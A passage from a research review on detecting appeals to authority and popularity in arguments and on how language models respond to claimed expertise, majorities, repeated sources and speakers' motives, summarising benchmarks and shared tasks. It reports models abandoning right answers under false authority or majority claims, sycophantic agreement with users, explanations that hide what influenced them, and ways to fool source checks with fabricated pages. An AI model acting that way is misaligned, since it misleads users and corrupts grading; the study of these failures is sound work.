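| veritas, using ModernBERT | Base | 5 | 6 |
| veritas, using RoBERTa | Enhanced | 13 | 11 |
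| uzh-tt (best on enhanced text) | Enhanced | 15 | 12 |

On base text, every participating team had a higher F1 for authority than for popularity, possibly because a comment citing an authority usually names a person or a profession, while "everyone" and "people" appear in many kinds of comments. ModernBERT applied the popularity label 24 times, six of them correctly. The grtsh result is harder to interpret because 27 of that run's answers across all types were missing or invalid, and Touché counted them as errors. A single comment changes popularity recall by 8 percentage points, so small differences between teams are not meaningful.

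Every comment in this sub-task was fallacious, so UZHCL's perfect recall for authority does not show that its system can recognise a bad authority. The useful figure would be the share of sound comments tagged "authority" that each detector flagged as fallacious, but the published results do not split false positives by tag. The test labels are public, so the teams could calculate this figure from their own predictions, though they would have only about 15 such comments if the test set contains a proportional share of them.

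The third sub-task provides less direct evidence about these comments, since a sound appeal to an expert should have an external basis. UZHCL had the best base run here too, but its F1 for external arguments was only 0.182. Only five of the 118 sound arguments were external. UZHCL found one of them and wrongly labelled five other arguments external. The grtsh system found three, but it applied the label 36 times. With so few external arguments, these results are very weak evidence of how well either system recognises testimony.

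Singh and colleagues' counts imply that about a quarter of the sound comments carry the authority or popularity tag, which would be nearly 30 of the 118 in the test set. By Touché's definitions, almost all of those should have an external basis, yet only five comments are labeled as having one. Unless the test set happened to leave out most of the tagged comments, either many of the tags were applied loosely or many of the basis labels are wrong. If the tags are loose, a comment tagged "authority" may mention an expert or an institution without relying on what they say, and a detector can then classify it as sound without judging any source.

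### What the outside check adds

Singh and colleagues' main comparison supports the same conclusion. The table gives the false positive rates of the same CoCoLoFa-trained ModernBERT on three sets of sound text from Reddit or modelled on it.

| Sound arguments | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Reddit corpus, ordinary non-fallacious class | 16.3% |
| Touché, chosen for resembling a fallacy | 26.2% |
| Scheme Foils, written to answer the critical question | 42.9% |

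Touché's selection made the test harder, moving it a little over a third of the way from the difficulty of the ordinary comments to that of the purpose-built ones. But when ModernBERT flagged a Touché comment, the fallacy type it gave matched the comment's tag only 15.1 per cent of the time. With eight types of nearly equal size, about 12.5 per cent would match by chance. So the resemblance that the organisers had in mind had little influence on ModernBERT.

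Some of this could be because ModernBERT misses schemes in rambling Reddit comments. However, writing style seems to have little effect on the overall rate, since ModernBERT flagged 24.6 per cent of the original, unedited comments and 26.2 per cent of the base versions. The Touché comments are also not counterparts of the constructed ones, so they may differ in topic and in other ways that affect the rate.

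Selecting real comments has a clear advantage over writing new ones, because people posted them as arguments in actual disputes. To make the selection stricter, an annotator could record which person or group each comment relies on and how the comment answers the critical questions about that source. It is also unsettled whether training on more such arguments would help. Singh and colleagues list as untested the idea that giving each scheme an equal share of sound examples would lower false positive rates.

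## Answering critical questions automatically

If a detector outputs only "appeal to authority", a reader can't tell whether it checked anything about the source. A program could instead do roughly what Walton recommends to people, which is to identify the scheme, look for answers to its critical questions, and only then judge the argument. Anyone who disagrees with the verdict can then see which answer led to it.

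*Enacting Social Argumentative Machines in Semantic Wikipedia* (2013) describes debate-modelling software that stored the expert opinion scheme with its six critical questions. Once somebody raised a question, the software blocked the conclusion until the matter was clear, but the people in the debate had to supply the answers. In *An Explainable Framework for Misinformation Identification via Critical Question Answering* (2025), Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence tried to automate the answers too.

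### A corpus of answered questions

To train and test such a program, Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence built a corpus called NLAS-CQ. They had an OpenAI model write 4,000 arguments, one for and one against each of 100 topics in each of 20 schemes. The prompt contained the scheme's template, so the arguments read like textbook examples, with every premise stated. Five people experienced in argumentation removed those that didn't match the assigned scheme, topic or side, which left 3,566.

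The annotators then answered critical questions about the arguments, choosing "no", "possibly no", "I'm not sure", "possibly yes" or "yes" and giving evidence for their choice. On a sample of one in ten, agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.42), even with "possibly yes" counted as "yes" and "possibly no" as "no". If experts who can look things up disagree this much, some of a program's recorded errors will be differences of opinion with the annotators.

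The annotators finished ten of the 20 schemes, which gave 4,687 answers about 1,794 arguments. The corpus contains 199 arguments from expert opinion and 183 from popular opinion, but neither scheme is among the ten. The closest of the ten is the argument from popular practice, with 177 arguments and two questions about each. NLAS-CQ therefore can't show how well a program answers the six questions about an expert.

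### Two stages and their scores

The first stage of the program estimates how probable each scheme is for a given argument and picks the most probable one, which determines the list of questions. The second stage takes the argument and one question at a time and answers yes or no.

Answering "yes" to a question can weaken the argument. One of the paper's examples compares owning a gun to driving a car, and the first question is whether differences between the two undermine the comparison. If any question lacks a good answer, the program treats the argument as potential misinformation and shows the user that question as the reason.

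| Task and system | Test arguments | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose one of 20 schemes, RoBERTa | Textbook style | 0.992 |
| Choose one of 20 schemes, RoBERTa | Spoken, from *Question Time* | 0.010 |
| The same, after extra training on spoken arguments | Spoken | 0.024 |
| Choose one of eight groups of schemes, after the same extra training | Spoken | 0.448 |
| Answer the questions, RoBERTa | Textbook style | 0.707 |
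| Answer the questions, RoBERTa with the annotators' evidence | Textbook style | 0.739 |
| Answer the questions, GPT-4 | Textbook style | 0.635 |
| Answer the questions, GPT-4 with the annotators' evidence | Textbook style | 0.625 |

The near-perfect first score was measured on arguments written from the same templates as the training data. On *Question Time*, RoBERTa almost never identified the scheme correctly. Even a classifier with the F1 of 0.29 from the larger study of that programme would match most arguments with the wrong list of questions.

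RoBERTa's second-stage mistakes were concentrated on certain questions. Even with the evidence, it was wrong more often than right on two of the three questions about analogies and on the question of whether a generalisation is strong. It was right no more than half the time on whether a large majority accepts a practice, the question closest to this report's subject. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence think answering that question depends on finding good outside information. GPT-4 answered yes too often, including to 53.3 per cent of the questions whose correct answer was no.

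RoBERTa also got more than a quarter of the answers wrong in each direction, which is worse than it sounds because one bad answer is enough to condemn an argument. Take a sound argument with six questions, and a program that gets each one wrong a quarter of the time, independently of the others. It will find at least one fault in 1 − 0.75⁶ of such arguments, or 82 per cent. To keep that figure below 10 per cent, it could get no more than about 1.7 per cent of its answers wrong. (This is arithmetic and not a result. The paper scores the two stages separately.)

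### Writing the questions

Walton's questions are templates, and a real debate speech may contain several arguments that need different templates. Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024), in *Critical Questions Generation*, proposed using language models to write the questions, partly because this doesn't require up-to-date knowledge. They compared questions from two 2023 models with questions from Walton's templates on 21 debate excerpts. About 16 per cent of the models' valid questions were about what a term meant, a type of question the templates don't include. But only 2.9 per cent (six questions) were about a claim's source, compared with 10.9 per cent (14) of the template questions. These counts are small, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the templates are worth keeping for appeals to authority.

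The same researchers then built a benchmark of 220 excerpts from debates and online discussions, with nearly 5,000 questions (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2025, *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*). Journalists and fact-checkers sorted the questions into three categories. The examples below concern the argument that you can skip sunscreen today because a Dr Smith says it is unnecessary in May. The argument and the first example question come from the paper.

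| Category | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | The answer could challenge an argument in the text | "Is Dr. Smith an expert in skin care?" |
| Unhelpful | The question is valid, but its answer is unlikely to challenge anything | "Can strong sun burn the skin?" |
| Invalid | The question can't challenge the text, for example because it misreads it, changes the subject or only tests comprehension | "Which month did Dr Smith mention?" |

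The first question is useful even if Dr Smith turns out to be a leading dermatologist, because its usefulness depends only on what the answer could have been. The benchmark measures how well a program asks questions, so a program could get full marks without finding out anything about Dr Smith.

Eleven language models, the newest from spring 2025, each wrote three questions per excerpt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average of 56.7 per cent of its questions counted as useful across three ways of scoring. About half the questions from the two Qwen models followed one of two stock patterns, one of which asks what evidence the speaker provides for a claim.

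In *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task*, Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues (2025) report on a competition in which 13 teams each wrote three questions for each of 34 excerpts. Favero and colleagues won with 69 useful questions out of 102 (67.6 per cent), compared with 54 for the better of the organisers' two baselines. Their system used GPT-4o to write eight candidate questions per excerpt, half of them with the help of argument schemes, and then to choose three.

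Choosing useful questions seems to have been harder than writing them. When Favero and colleagues tested smaller models on the training data, 59.3 per cent of the chosen questions were useful, against 55.9 per cent for a random choice from the same candidates. A perfect selector would have reached 93.5 per cent. In the benchmark, models that labelled questions directly also agreed with people hardly more than chance would predict.

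Three of the top four teams used argument schemes, though other teams found that schemes didn't help or made the questions stilted. Zhou, Saadat-Yazdi and Kökciyan (2025), in *DayDreamer at CQs-Gen 2025*, had a model fill in the scheme's template before it wrote any questions. Their system came fourth but did poorly on arguments from expert opinion, and Calvo Figueras and colleagues take this to show how much the questions depend on the filled-in template. If it names the wrong person as the expert, every later question will be about the wrong person. Many systems also invented details, such as which trade agreement Hillary Clinton meant in a short excerpt that doesn't name it.

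*CRITICS* (Agerri, Aldabe and colleagues, 2026), a plan for tools that would put critical questions to science students, still describes generating these questions as largely unexplored. But generation is probably not the main obstacle for a short comment that cites one expert, because the six standard questions already fit and a current model should have little trouble inserting the expert's name.

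### A good defence is not a true answer

Newer models can defend a position quite well under critical questioning. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) gave nine of them 200 moral dilemmas. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the scheme behind each model's reasoning and adapted that scheme's critical questions to the case. The tested model then answered, and two separate language model calls judged whether its claims were reasonable, relevant and sufficient. The share of defences that failed at least one of these criteria ranged from 1.0 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 54.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

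Defences that scored low on sufficiency contained more words like "might" and more open expressions of doubt. Penalising hedging may be fair in a moral argument, where nobody can look up the right answer and the model is supposed to defend a position, but it would be a bad standard for checking a source. If a model is asked whether an air-conditioning firm pays Anna Keller and it hasn't looked, it should answer that it doesn't know, yet a judge who rewards commitment would prefer a confident made-up answer. The program that Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence built has a related fault, because it must answer yes or no even though their annotators could choose "I'm not sure".

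### One comment through the pipeline

Take the fuller version of the heatwave comment, which backs the radio forecast with Keller's post at the university and twenty years of measurements.

The program first has to recognise an argument from expert opinion. It could easily choose "position to know" instead, because Keller has spent twenty years taking measurements. *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (2026) reproduces templates for the two schemes that differ only in whether the source is an expert in the subject or in a position to know about it. But position to know has just three critical questions: whether the source is in such a position, is honest, and made the claim. A program that chose this scheme would never check what other climatologists think or what the measurements show.

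With the right scheme, the program can fill in the six questions and start looking. The findings in this table are invented.

| Question | Where the program looks | What it finds | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Keller a credible climatologist? | Staff page, publication record | A professor with a long list of papers | Yes |
| Do regional heatwaves belong to climatology? | General knowledge | They do | Yes |
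| Did Keller say this? | The station's recording | Keller said heatwaves would get worse "if emissions keep rising" | Partly |
| Is Keller honest and free of conflicts of interest? | Funding statements, company reports | No payments listed | Unknown |
| Do other climatologists agree? | A national assessment that Keller did not work on | It expects more heatwaves in the region | Yes |
| Does Keller have evidence? | Published measurements and models | A rising trend and a forecast based on it | Yes |

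The field question is the only one that doesn't require a search. A language model may have learned from its training data what climatologists generally expect, but that information may be out of date, and a reader can't inspect it as they could a report.

The program's conclusion should depend on how it treats "unknown". Under the paper's rule, an argument without a good answer to every question is potential misinformation, so the unanswered question about honesty would be enough to flag the comment. That seems far too strict, because no search can prove that somebody is honest, so nearly every appeal to an expert would fail. The rules of Carneades instead require the challenger to show dishonesty. Under those rules the argument stands, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that heatwaves will get worse if emissions keep rising.

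A reader who saw only "fallacious" or "sound" would not learn about the missing condition. Chang and Chang (2026), in *TRACE*, propose a standard record of an AI system's reasoning that includes what the system tested, what failed and what is still missing, along with the verdict. They present a design without performance results, but such a record would preserve both the condition and the "unknown".

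### How well programs check a source

A credential check is easiest if the expert cooperates. *πCreds* (2026) describes a system that infers credentials from private records. One example is a score for expertise in an academic field, based on what a person can see after logging in to a university portal. This could help a forum decide who may answer questions about climate, but it would not help check Keller's credentials, because Keller didn't write the comment and may not know that it exists.

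Checking what a source said involves finding out whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) separates these two tasks for citations. For the Keller comment, the tasks are to find out whether the interview took place and whether Keller made the forecast in it.

On the first task, *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a program that flagged 94 of 100 fabricated citations, mostly because the listed authors didn't match any real paper. The test included no genuine citations, so it doesn't measure how often the program flags those by mistake, and a program that flagged everything would have scored 100.

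*Beyond fabrication* (2026) addresses the second task, for numbers in papers written by AI research agents. The simplest method searches the cited source for the number. On 60 claims kept aside for the final test, it accepted every correct attribution but also 87 per cent of the incorrect ones, because a number like 12 appears somewhere in most papers. A strict setting accepted only 34 per cent of the correct attributions, but 95 per cent of the claims it accepted were correctly attributed.

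Those figures imply that about 66 per cent of the attributions were correct. The probability that an attribution is correct rises to 95 per cent if the strict check accepts it, but falls only to about 57 per cent if it doesn't. Confirmation is therefore much stronger evidence than failure to confirm. A program that answered "no, the source didn't say that" whenever the check failed to confirm an attribution would reject about two in three correct ones. The same mistake is possible with quotations from a radio interview, though they may be easier or harder to check than numbers in papers.

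### When the retrieved source is no better

A search can also return another appeal to authority, such as a paper's acceptance by a conference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) documents 100 citations invented by AI in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. Some of the invented citations had a working link or identifier that belonged to something else. Reviewers concentrate on methods and results and probably did not check the citations, so a program cannot treat a paper's acceptance as proof that its citations are real.

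Repetition makes this worse. *sciwrite-lint* (2026) cites a finding that the same fabricated citation appeared in 16 papers. A program that counted these as 16 confirmations would be treating repetition as independent evidence.

Real evidence from a respectable source on the right topic can also fail to answer the question. NLAS-CQ includes an argument from popular practice about cryptocurrencies, and one question is whether there is evidence that a large majority accepts them. In this case a person chose the evidence, which is the view of a committee of British MPs that "unbacked" crypto assets resemble gambling. The committee may well be right, but its opinion does not show how many people use or accept cryptocurrencies.

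The model that reads the search results may also give them too much weight. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found that language models moved further towards an endorsed answer as the endorser's rank rose, even when the answer was wrong.

### The regress, and why partial checks still help

A sceptic can extend Hardwig's worry about laypeople to software and object that these checks achieve nothing, because each one relies on another source. To check Keller, the program relies on the university's website. To check the website, it relies on whoever confirms that the university is genuine, and the same six questions apply to them. The program must either keep checking forever or eventually rely on a source it hasn't checked, which is what it was going to flag the commenter for doing.

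A check can provide evidence even if nothing else has certified it. The sceptic's objection assumes otherwise, though the sceptic is right that the search never reaches a source that needs no trust. Suppose the listener thinks Keller is equally likely to be a genuine climatologist or to forecast no better than the air-conditioning salesman. The program consults a staff page, a journal's author list and a conference programme. None of these is very reliable, since each would confirm Keller with probability 0.9 if Keller were genuine and 0.3 if not.

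| Confirmations | Probability that Keller is genuine | Probability of worse heatwaves after the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| One | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Two, independent | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Three, independent | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Three, all copied from one source | 0.75 | 0.51 |

Complete trust in Keller would give 0.66, so three mediocre checks recover most of what the doubt removed, and nobody has to certify the staff page first. *Hallucination Detector* recommends the same approach for citations, because a fabricated citation that happens to match one scholarly index is less likely to match several.

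The sceptic can ask where 0.9 and 0.3 come from. The best answer is to test the checks on cases where the truth is already known, as *Beyond fabrication* does with its attributions. We still have to trust whoever established the truth in those cases, but testing can catch a bad check. Goldman's preferred check, the expert's track record, is more direct because it requires us to trust thermometer readings but not another expert's opinion of Keller.

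Independence is the harder condition to meet, particularly when somebody is trying to fool the program. A person who invents a climatologist and knows which pages the program consults can put up a staff page, a journal article and a conference schedule in an afternoon. The program would find three confirmations that appear to come from different institutions, but they should count as no more than one because the same person made them all.

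## How language models respond to claims of authority and majority

Describing an invented climatologist in the conversation may be enough to mislead a language model, even without web pages to support the claim. Researchers have measured how often models change their answers when a message cites an expert or a majority, and most researchers count a change to a wrong answer as a failure. But a model that gives a qualified source due weight will sometimes repeat that source's mistakes.

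### Fallacious arguments against known facts

Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, introduced LoFa, a benchmark of 1,952 factual questions. Nearly every question comes with ten arguments for a wrong answer, each built on a different fallacy. The test has three steps:

1. The model answers the question. The test continues only if the answer is right.
2. The model reads a bare false claim, such as that silicon is the most abundant element in the Earth's crust. (It is oxygen.) If the model accepts the claim, the test ends.
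3. The model reads up to three passages that use one fallacy to argue for the same claim, and answers the question again after each.

The score is the share of the remaining questions on which the model has not switched to a wrong answer after the third passage. The table gives scores for appeal to authority and the average for all ten fallacies on two of the four question sets.

| Model | Authority, first Natural Questions set | All fallacies, same set | Authority, TruthfulQA | All fallacies, TruthfulQA |
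|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.2% | 45.0% | 69.8% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.1% | 69.6% | 88.4% | 82.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.5% | 47.9% | 55.6% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4 | 39.2% | 70.9% | 71.1% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.0% | 90.4% | 86.4% | 94.3% |

Appeal to authority was the most effective fallacy against both GPT models on all four question sets, and against DeepSeek-V3 on three. The Llama models failed far more often against equivocation, which uses one word in two senses, than against appeal to authority. GPT-4's score of 39.2 per cent against authority on one question set is unusually low, since it scored between 71 and 79 per cent on the other three. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its scores against most fallacies by 7 to 13 points but lowered its score against authority by 1.9. All the models date from 2023 or 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to current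 models.

Changing the answer from oxygen to silicon is plainly a mistake, but its cause is less clear. In the example appeal to authority, a Dr Helena Richter, chair of the "International Geological Union", reports that an analysis of 10,000 samples found the crust to be 62 per cent silicon. Both the expert and the data are invented, and the passage adds that doubting such people is "scientific heresy", an attempt to shame the doubter. Real data of that kind would be a good reason to reconsider. The example of circular reasoning contains no measurements, so appeals to authority may have worked better partly because they came with more apparent evidence.

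Shen and colleagues' definition of appeal to authority includes both citing irrelevant or fake authorities and relying on authoritative opinion alone, as if authorities were always right. Like the definition in the propaganda corpus, it can cover appeals to genuine experts. LoFa also contains no arguments for right answers, so a model that never changed an answer would get a perfect score, even if it ignored every user who cited a real expert to correct it.

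An earlier benchmark, LOGICOM, used questions of opinion. In *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?*, Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 argue for 200 claims, such as that declawing cats should be illegal, against GPT-4 or another GPT-3.5. When another model rewrote the persuader's messages to include fallacies, the opposing GPT-3.5 changed sides 41 per cent more often than it did with ordinary reasoning, and GPT-4 69 per cent more often. These are relative increases, so a rise from 10 to 14.1 per cent would count as 41 per cent. The figures also pool appeals to authority and popular opinion with many other fallacies. The claims have no agreed right answer, so a change of sides need not be an error, which is why Shen and colleagues chose factual questions.

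### Models as judges

Developers often use one language model to grade the answers of others. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) lists biases that can affect the grading model's verdict. These include authority bias, where an authoritative reference sways the verdict, and bandwagon bias, where a majority opinion sways it.

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, tested how claims of authority and majority affect five models acting as judges, two of which reason at length before answering. In the preference tasks, the models chose the better of two responses. In the factual tasks, they chose among ten answers to a question in mathematics, chemistry, history or psychology. Wang and colleagues then added a false statement that a majority or an authority supported a wrong answer. The table averages their results over the five models and the four datasets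 of each kind.

| Added statement | Accuracy on preference tasks | Accuracy on factual tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A majority supports the wrong answer | 71% before, 46% after | 65% before, 63% after |
| An authority supports the wrong answer | 69% before, 71% after | 65% before, 51% after |

Each kind of statement misled the judge most where it would have been most relevant if true. In the preference tasks, the right answer is the response that human labellers preferred, so a report that most people prefer the other response is good evidence of which answer is right. On a chemistry question, an expert is a better guide than a crowd. The statements were false, but a model with no way to check them could reasonably give them some weight.

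Even so, a model that changes its answer to match the majority is a bad judge. People use a judge to get a further opinion, and a judge that repeats the majority's verdict adds no more than a voter who copies a leader. The same change of answer can be sensible in an assistant meant to give the best estimate and a fault in a grader.

Wang and colleagues say that reasoning models tend to be more vulnerable to bandwagon bias, but their figures for the preference tasks suggest the opposite. DeepSeek-R1 lost less accuracy than DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart, on all four datasets, and a reasoning version of Llama 3.3 lost less than the original on three. The results were mixed when the researchers added claims of authority to factual questions. DeepSeek-R1 did at least as well as V3 in every subject, while the reasoning Llama did worse than the original in three of four. Comparisons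 between individual models are also unreliable, because even without an added statement, the reasoning Llama scored 37 per cent in mathematics in one experiment and 57 per cent in the other.

### Six agents who agree

The majority can also consist of other AI agents. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) tested 11 models on 3,299 multiple-choice questions, mostly about reasoning. Each model answered alone, then again after six other agents had all given the same answer.

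| Model | Right answers abandoned when the six were wrong | Wrong answers corrected when the six were right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 95.3% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9% | 56.1% |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7% | 35.9% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0% | 29.0% |

Weng and colleagues count both columns as conformity, though they accept that following the group to a right answer can be useful. Qwen2-7B followed the group almost regardless of whether the group was right. The three larger models were two to three times as likely to follow the group to a right answer as to a wrong one, so they must have been using something besides how many agreed, presumably their own work on the question.

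Two further tests gave the six agents a track record. In the first, the agents answered correctly for five rounds and then gave a wrong answer. GPT-4o abandoned 37.9 per cent of its right answers, compared with 24.4 per cent when the agents had no record. Nobody told the models which earlier answers were right, but a model that could work this out had good reason to trust the group more. Goldman recommends using track records this way, so a test in which a reliable source fails on the last question will penalise some sensible deference.

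The second test reversed the pattern, with the other agents giving wrong answers for five rounds and then a right one. Llama3-70B abandoned 69.9 per cent of the right answers it had given alone. Weng and colleagues include this in their conformity rate, although the model was moving away from the group. Some distrust of agents that have been wrong five times is reasonable, but it usually justifies ignoring their answer rather than giving up one's own because they share it.

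The effect depended heavily on unanimity. In the second test, Llama3-70B's rate fell to 32.6 per cent when only three of the six agents agreed. Weng and colleagues varied how many agents agreed but not how independent they were.

The models' explanations did little to show who had influenced them. Weng and colleagues asked two models about 514 answers that had changed in line with one of the tests. Llama3-70B's explanations mentioned the other agents' influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2-72B's did so in only 7 of 260.

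### Varying the source's competence

*Who Endorsed It?* added one line to exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine, stating which answer a person thought was right. The person had one of four ranks, such as first-year medical student or board-certified physician, and gave no reasons. People of each rank endorsed the right answer in one version of a question and a wrong answer in another, so readers can compare the benefits of deference with its harms.

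The table shows the results for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The model scored 54.3 per cent without any endorsement.

| Endorser | Accuracy when the endorser is right | Accuracy when the endorser is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | 41.6% | 52.4% |
| Third-year medical student | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| Chief medical resident | 65.9% | 45.0% |
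| Board-certified physician | 92.4% | 18.7% |

The paper calls the whole pattern "authority bias" and concentrates on the harm in the last column. Whether deferring to the physician was a mistake depends on how often physicians are right. If *p* is that probability, and their mistakes fall evenly across the questions, the model's expected accuracy is

0.924 × *p* + 0.187 × (1 − *p*)

This score is higher than 54.3 per cent whenever *p* is above about 0.48. With a physician who is right 90 per cent of the time, the model would score 85 per cent, much higher than it scores on its own. Always copying that physician would score 90 per cent, so on that assumption the model deferred slightly too little.

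The response to first-year students is much harder to defend. Their endorsement lowered the model's accuracy whether they were right or wrong, and lowered it more when they were right. The model apparently moved away from whatever answer the student chose. Two Gemma models did the same on these questions. A first-year student may be a weak source on medicine, but presumably does better than random guessing, so the endorsement should count slightly in an answer's favour.

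The paper also concludes that reasoning doesn't protect models from being swayed by authority, but the reasoning models it tested seem to have answered without reasoning first, because it took each answer directly from the probabilities they assigned to the options. One of them, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, scored 25.7 per cent on MedQA without an endorsement, about what guessing among four options would give.

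The researchers reduced the effect by changing the models' internal activations. They measured the difference between a model's activations on correct answers written in a professor's style and on correct answers written in a school pupil's style, then subtracted it while the model answered exam questions. This brought accuracy back towards its normal level when a physician endorsed a wrong answer. It may also remove the benefit when the physician is right, and with any reasonably good physician that loss would outweigh the gain.

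All these endorsers are third parties. When the endorser is the user, as in "I'm a cardiologist, and the answer is B," a model may also agree just to please the user. *Who Endorsed It?* cites work from 2023 in which models went along with users' incorrect statements, a tendency known as sycophancy. An experimenter could separate sycophancy from deference to expertise by having the same user claim to be a cardiologist in some conversations and a carpenter in others, and support right and wrong answers equally often. Agreement with the carpenter would roughly measure sycophancy, and any extra agreement with the cardiologist would show how much weight the model gives the claimed expertise. How much weight it should give would still depend on how often such claims are true.

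### Varying independence

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, studied how language models respond when two sources contradict each other. They gave 13 open models two tables about a fictional person, building or event that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth. Both details were equally plausible. They measured how much the probability of an answer changed when they named the sources. They tested every pair in both orders because models often favour an answer for its position.

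The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. That is a sensible default for a date of birth, which a civil registry is more likely to know than a stranger online, but it would be a poor rule to apply to every subject. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 experiment in which American participants found Robert Oppenheimer more credible than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on atomic submarines. They decline to say which ranking models should have, and because the facts are invented, there is no right answer to check the models against.

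Their experiments on repetition allow a firmer verdict. They set a government agency against social media users and varied how the users' version appeared.

| How the users' version appeared | Average change in preference, in points |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | 33.9 |
| One user, with the same table twice | 30.0 |
| Two users, named together above one table | 6.2 |

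In the first two arrangements, every model came to prefer the social media version. Repeating one user's table adds no evidence, though a second user might add some. Yet the repetition had almost as much effect as the second user, and two users had little effect when their table appeared only once. The models were responding mainly to how often the text appeared, not to how many people supported it. This is an error regardless of which date of birth was correct. A single account could exploit it by posting the same claim several times where a model's search will find it.

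The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Academic titles made only a small difference, which is reasonable for facts such as a date of birth.

A model's answer about which source is more credible doesn't reliably predict which one it will follow. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the preference the model stated was significantly stronger than the one its behaviour showed, but in the same direction. In 38, it was the reverse.

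Schuster and colleagues also told models to assess the sources and ignore repetition. This helped, but in most cases it didn't restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning a small Gemma model worked better when combined with a prompt about credibility. In one comparison, it reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2 per cent while the model kept 72.5 per cent of its original preference between the sources. The training rewarded the model for giving the same answer with and without the repeated table, so it targeted the false evidence from repetition and preserved most of the model's deference to sources.

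### Varying motives

A competent source may still have a reason to mislead, and people take this into account. According to *Under the Influence* (2026), for example, they find scientific research less credible when they learn it was privately funded.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested whether models consider a speaker's motives. They began with a game in which two players estimate the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow dots in an image. The second player then either receives advice from the first or secretly sees the first player's answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, like people, moved their estimates further towards a secretly observed answer than towards advice. They also moved further when the players shared a reward than when they competed. Both responses make sense, because a rival may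 give bad advice but has no reason to record a bad answer privately.

The next experiment had an explicit standard of rationality. It assumes that a speaker chooses what to recommend by weighing the listener's reward against the speaker's own:

combined reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for pure self-interest to 1 for pure altruism. Suppose a good air conditioner is worth 5 to a buyer and a bad one −5, and a salesman with a λ of 0.1 earns 10 on either. The salesman's combined reward is 9.5 for a good unit and 8.5 for a bad one, so his recommendation reveals very little about quality. For a friend with a λ of 0.8 and no commission, the rewards are 4 and −4. The friend has a strong reason to recommend only good units, so the listener should give the friend's recommendation much more weight.

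Wu and colleagues had strangers, neighbours, friends and lovers recommend options in finance, property and medicine, for payments of $0 to $1,000. They asked each model to rate how much it trusted each speaker, how attractive each payment was and how good the option seemed after the recommendation. They then used the first two ratings to predict the third. The correlation between the predicted and actual ratings was 0.91 for GPT-4o, 0.85 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.88 for Llama 3.3-70B.

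Reasoning models did worse, with about 0.7 for OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.79 when it received the recommendation itself but −0.14 when it was advising a user who had received it, which is the role an assistant would usually have.

This benchmark comes closer than most to testing whether deference is warranted, because a model scores lower if it trusts a paid stranger as much as an unpaid friend after rating their trustworthiness differently. But the benchmark relies on the model's own trust ratings, so it measures only consistency. A model that trusted all salesmen completely could also score well, as long as its opinions of the products were consistent with that trust.

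The consistency almost disappeared with real advertisements. Wu and colleagues took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the brand names, and asked three models about the channel's trustworthiness, the benefit of the sponsorship to the channel and the quality of the product. All the correlations were below 0.2. Adding a sentence that asked the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, significantly in eight of them. The highest was still only 0.31. With the added sentence, the models usually did better on short transcripts than on long ones, which suggests that other material distracted them from the sponsor's motive.

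Some of the drop may not be a failure. An advertisement describes the product as well as praising it, and the formula doesn't account for that description or for how much the presenter knows. A model that reasonably based its rating on the product's features would therefore score lower. Still, the models improved when they were simply reminded, which suggests that they often had the relevant information and didn't use it.

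Offering a model an inducement can also make it more cautious. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026), AI agents working on audits received messages that pushed an estimate in one direction, some of which also contained an inducement, such as a hint about future employment. Compared with neutral filler of the same length, the inducement made the agents move slightly less towards the suggested figure. It also made them 41 percentage points more likely to escalate the matter and 59 points more likely to name a threat, which in auditing means something that could compromise the auditor's judgement. Auditing standards call for this response, so in this case the change was almost certainly an improvement.

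The exact wording also affected yielding. One piece of filler, in which a partner at the firm said they had reviewed the file and found the papers in order, reduced yielding on its own. Small differences between messages are therefore hard to attribute to the inducement alone.

### Grok 4 and its owner's opinions

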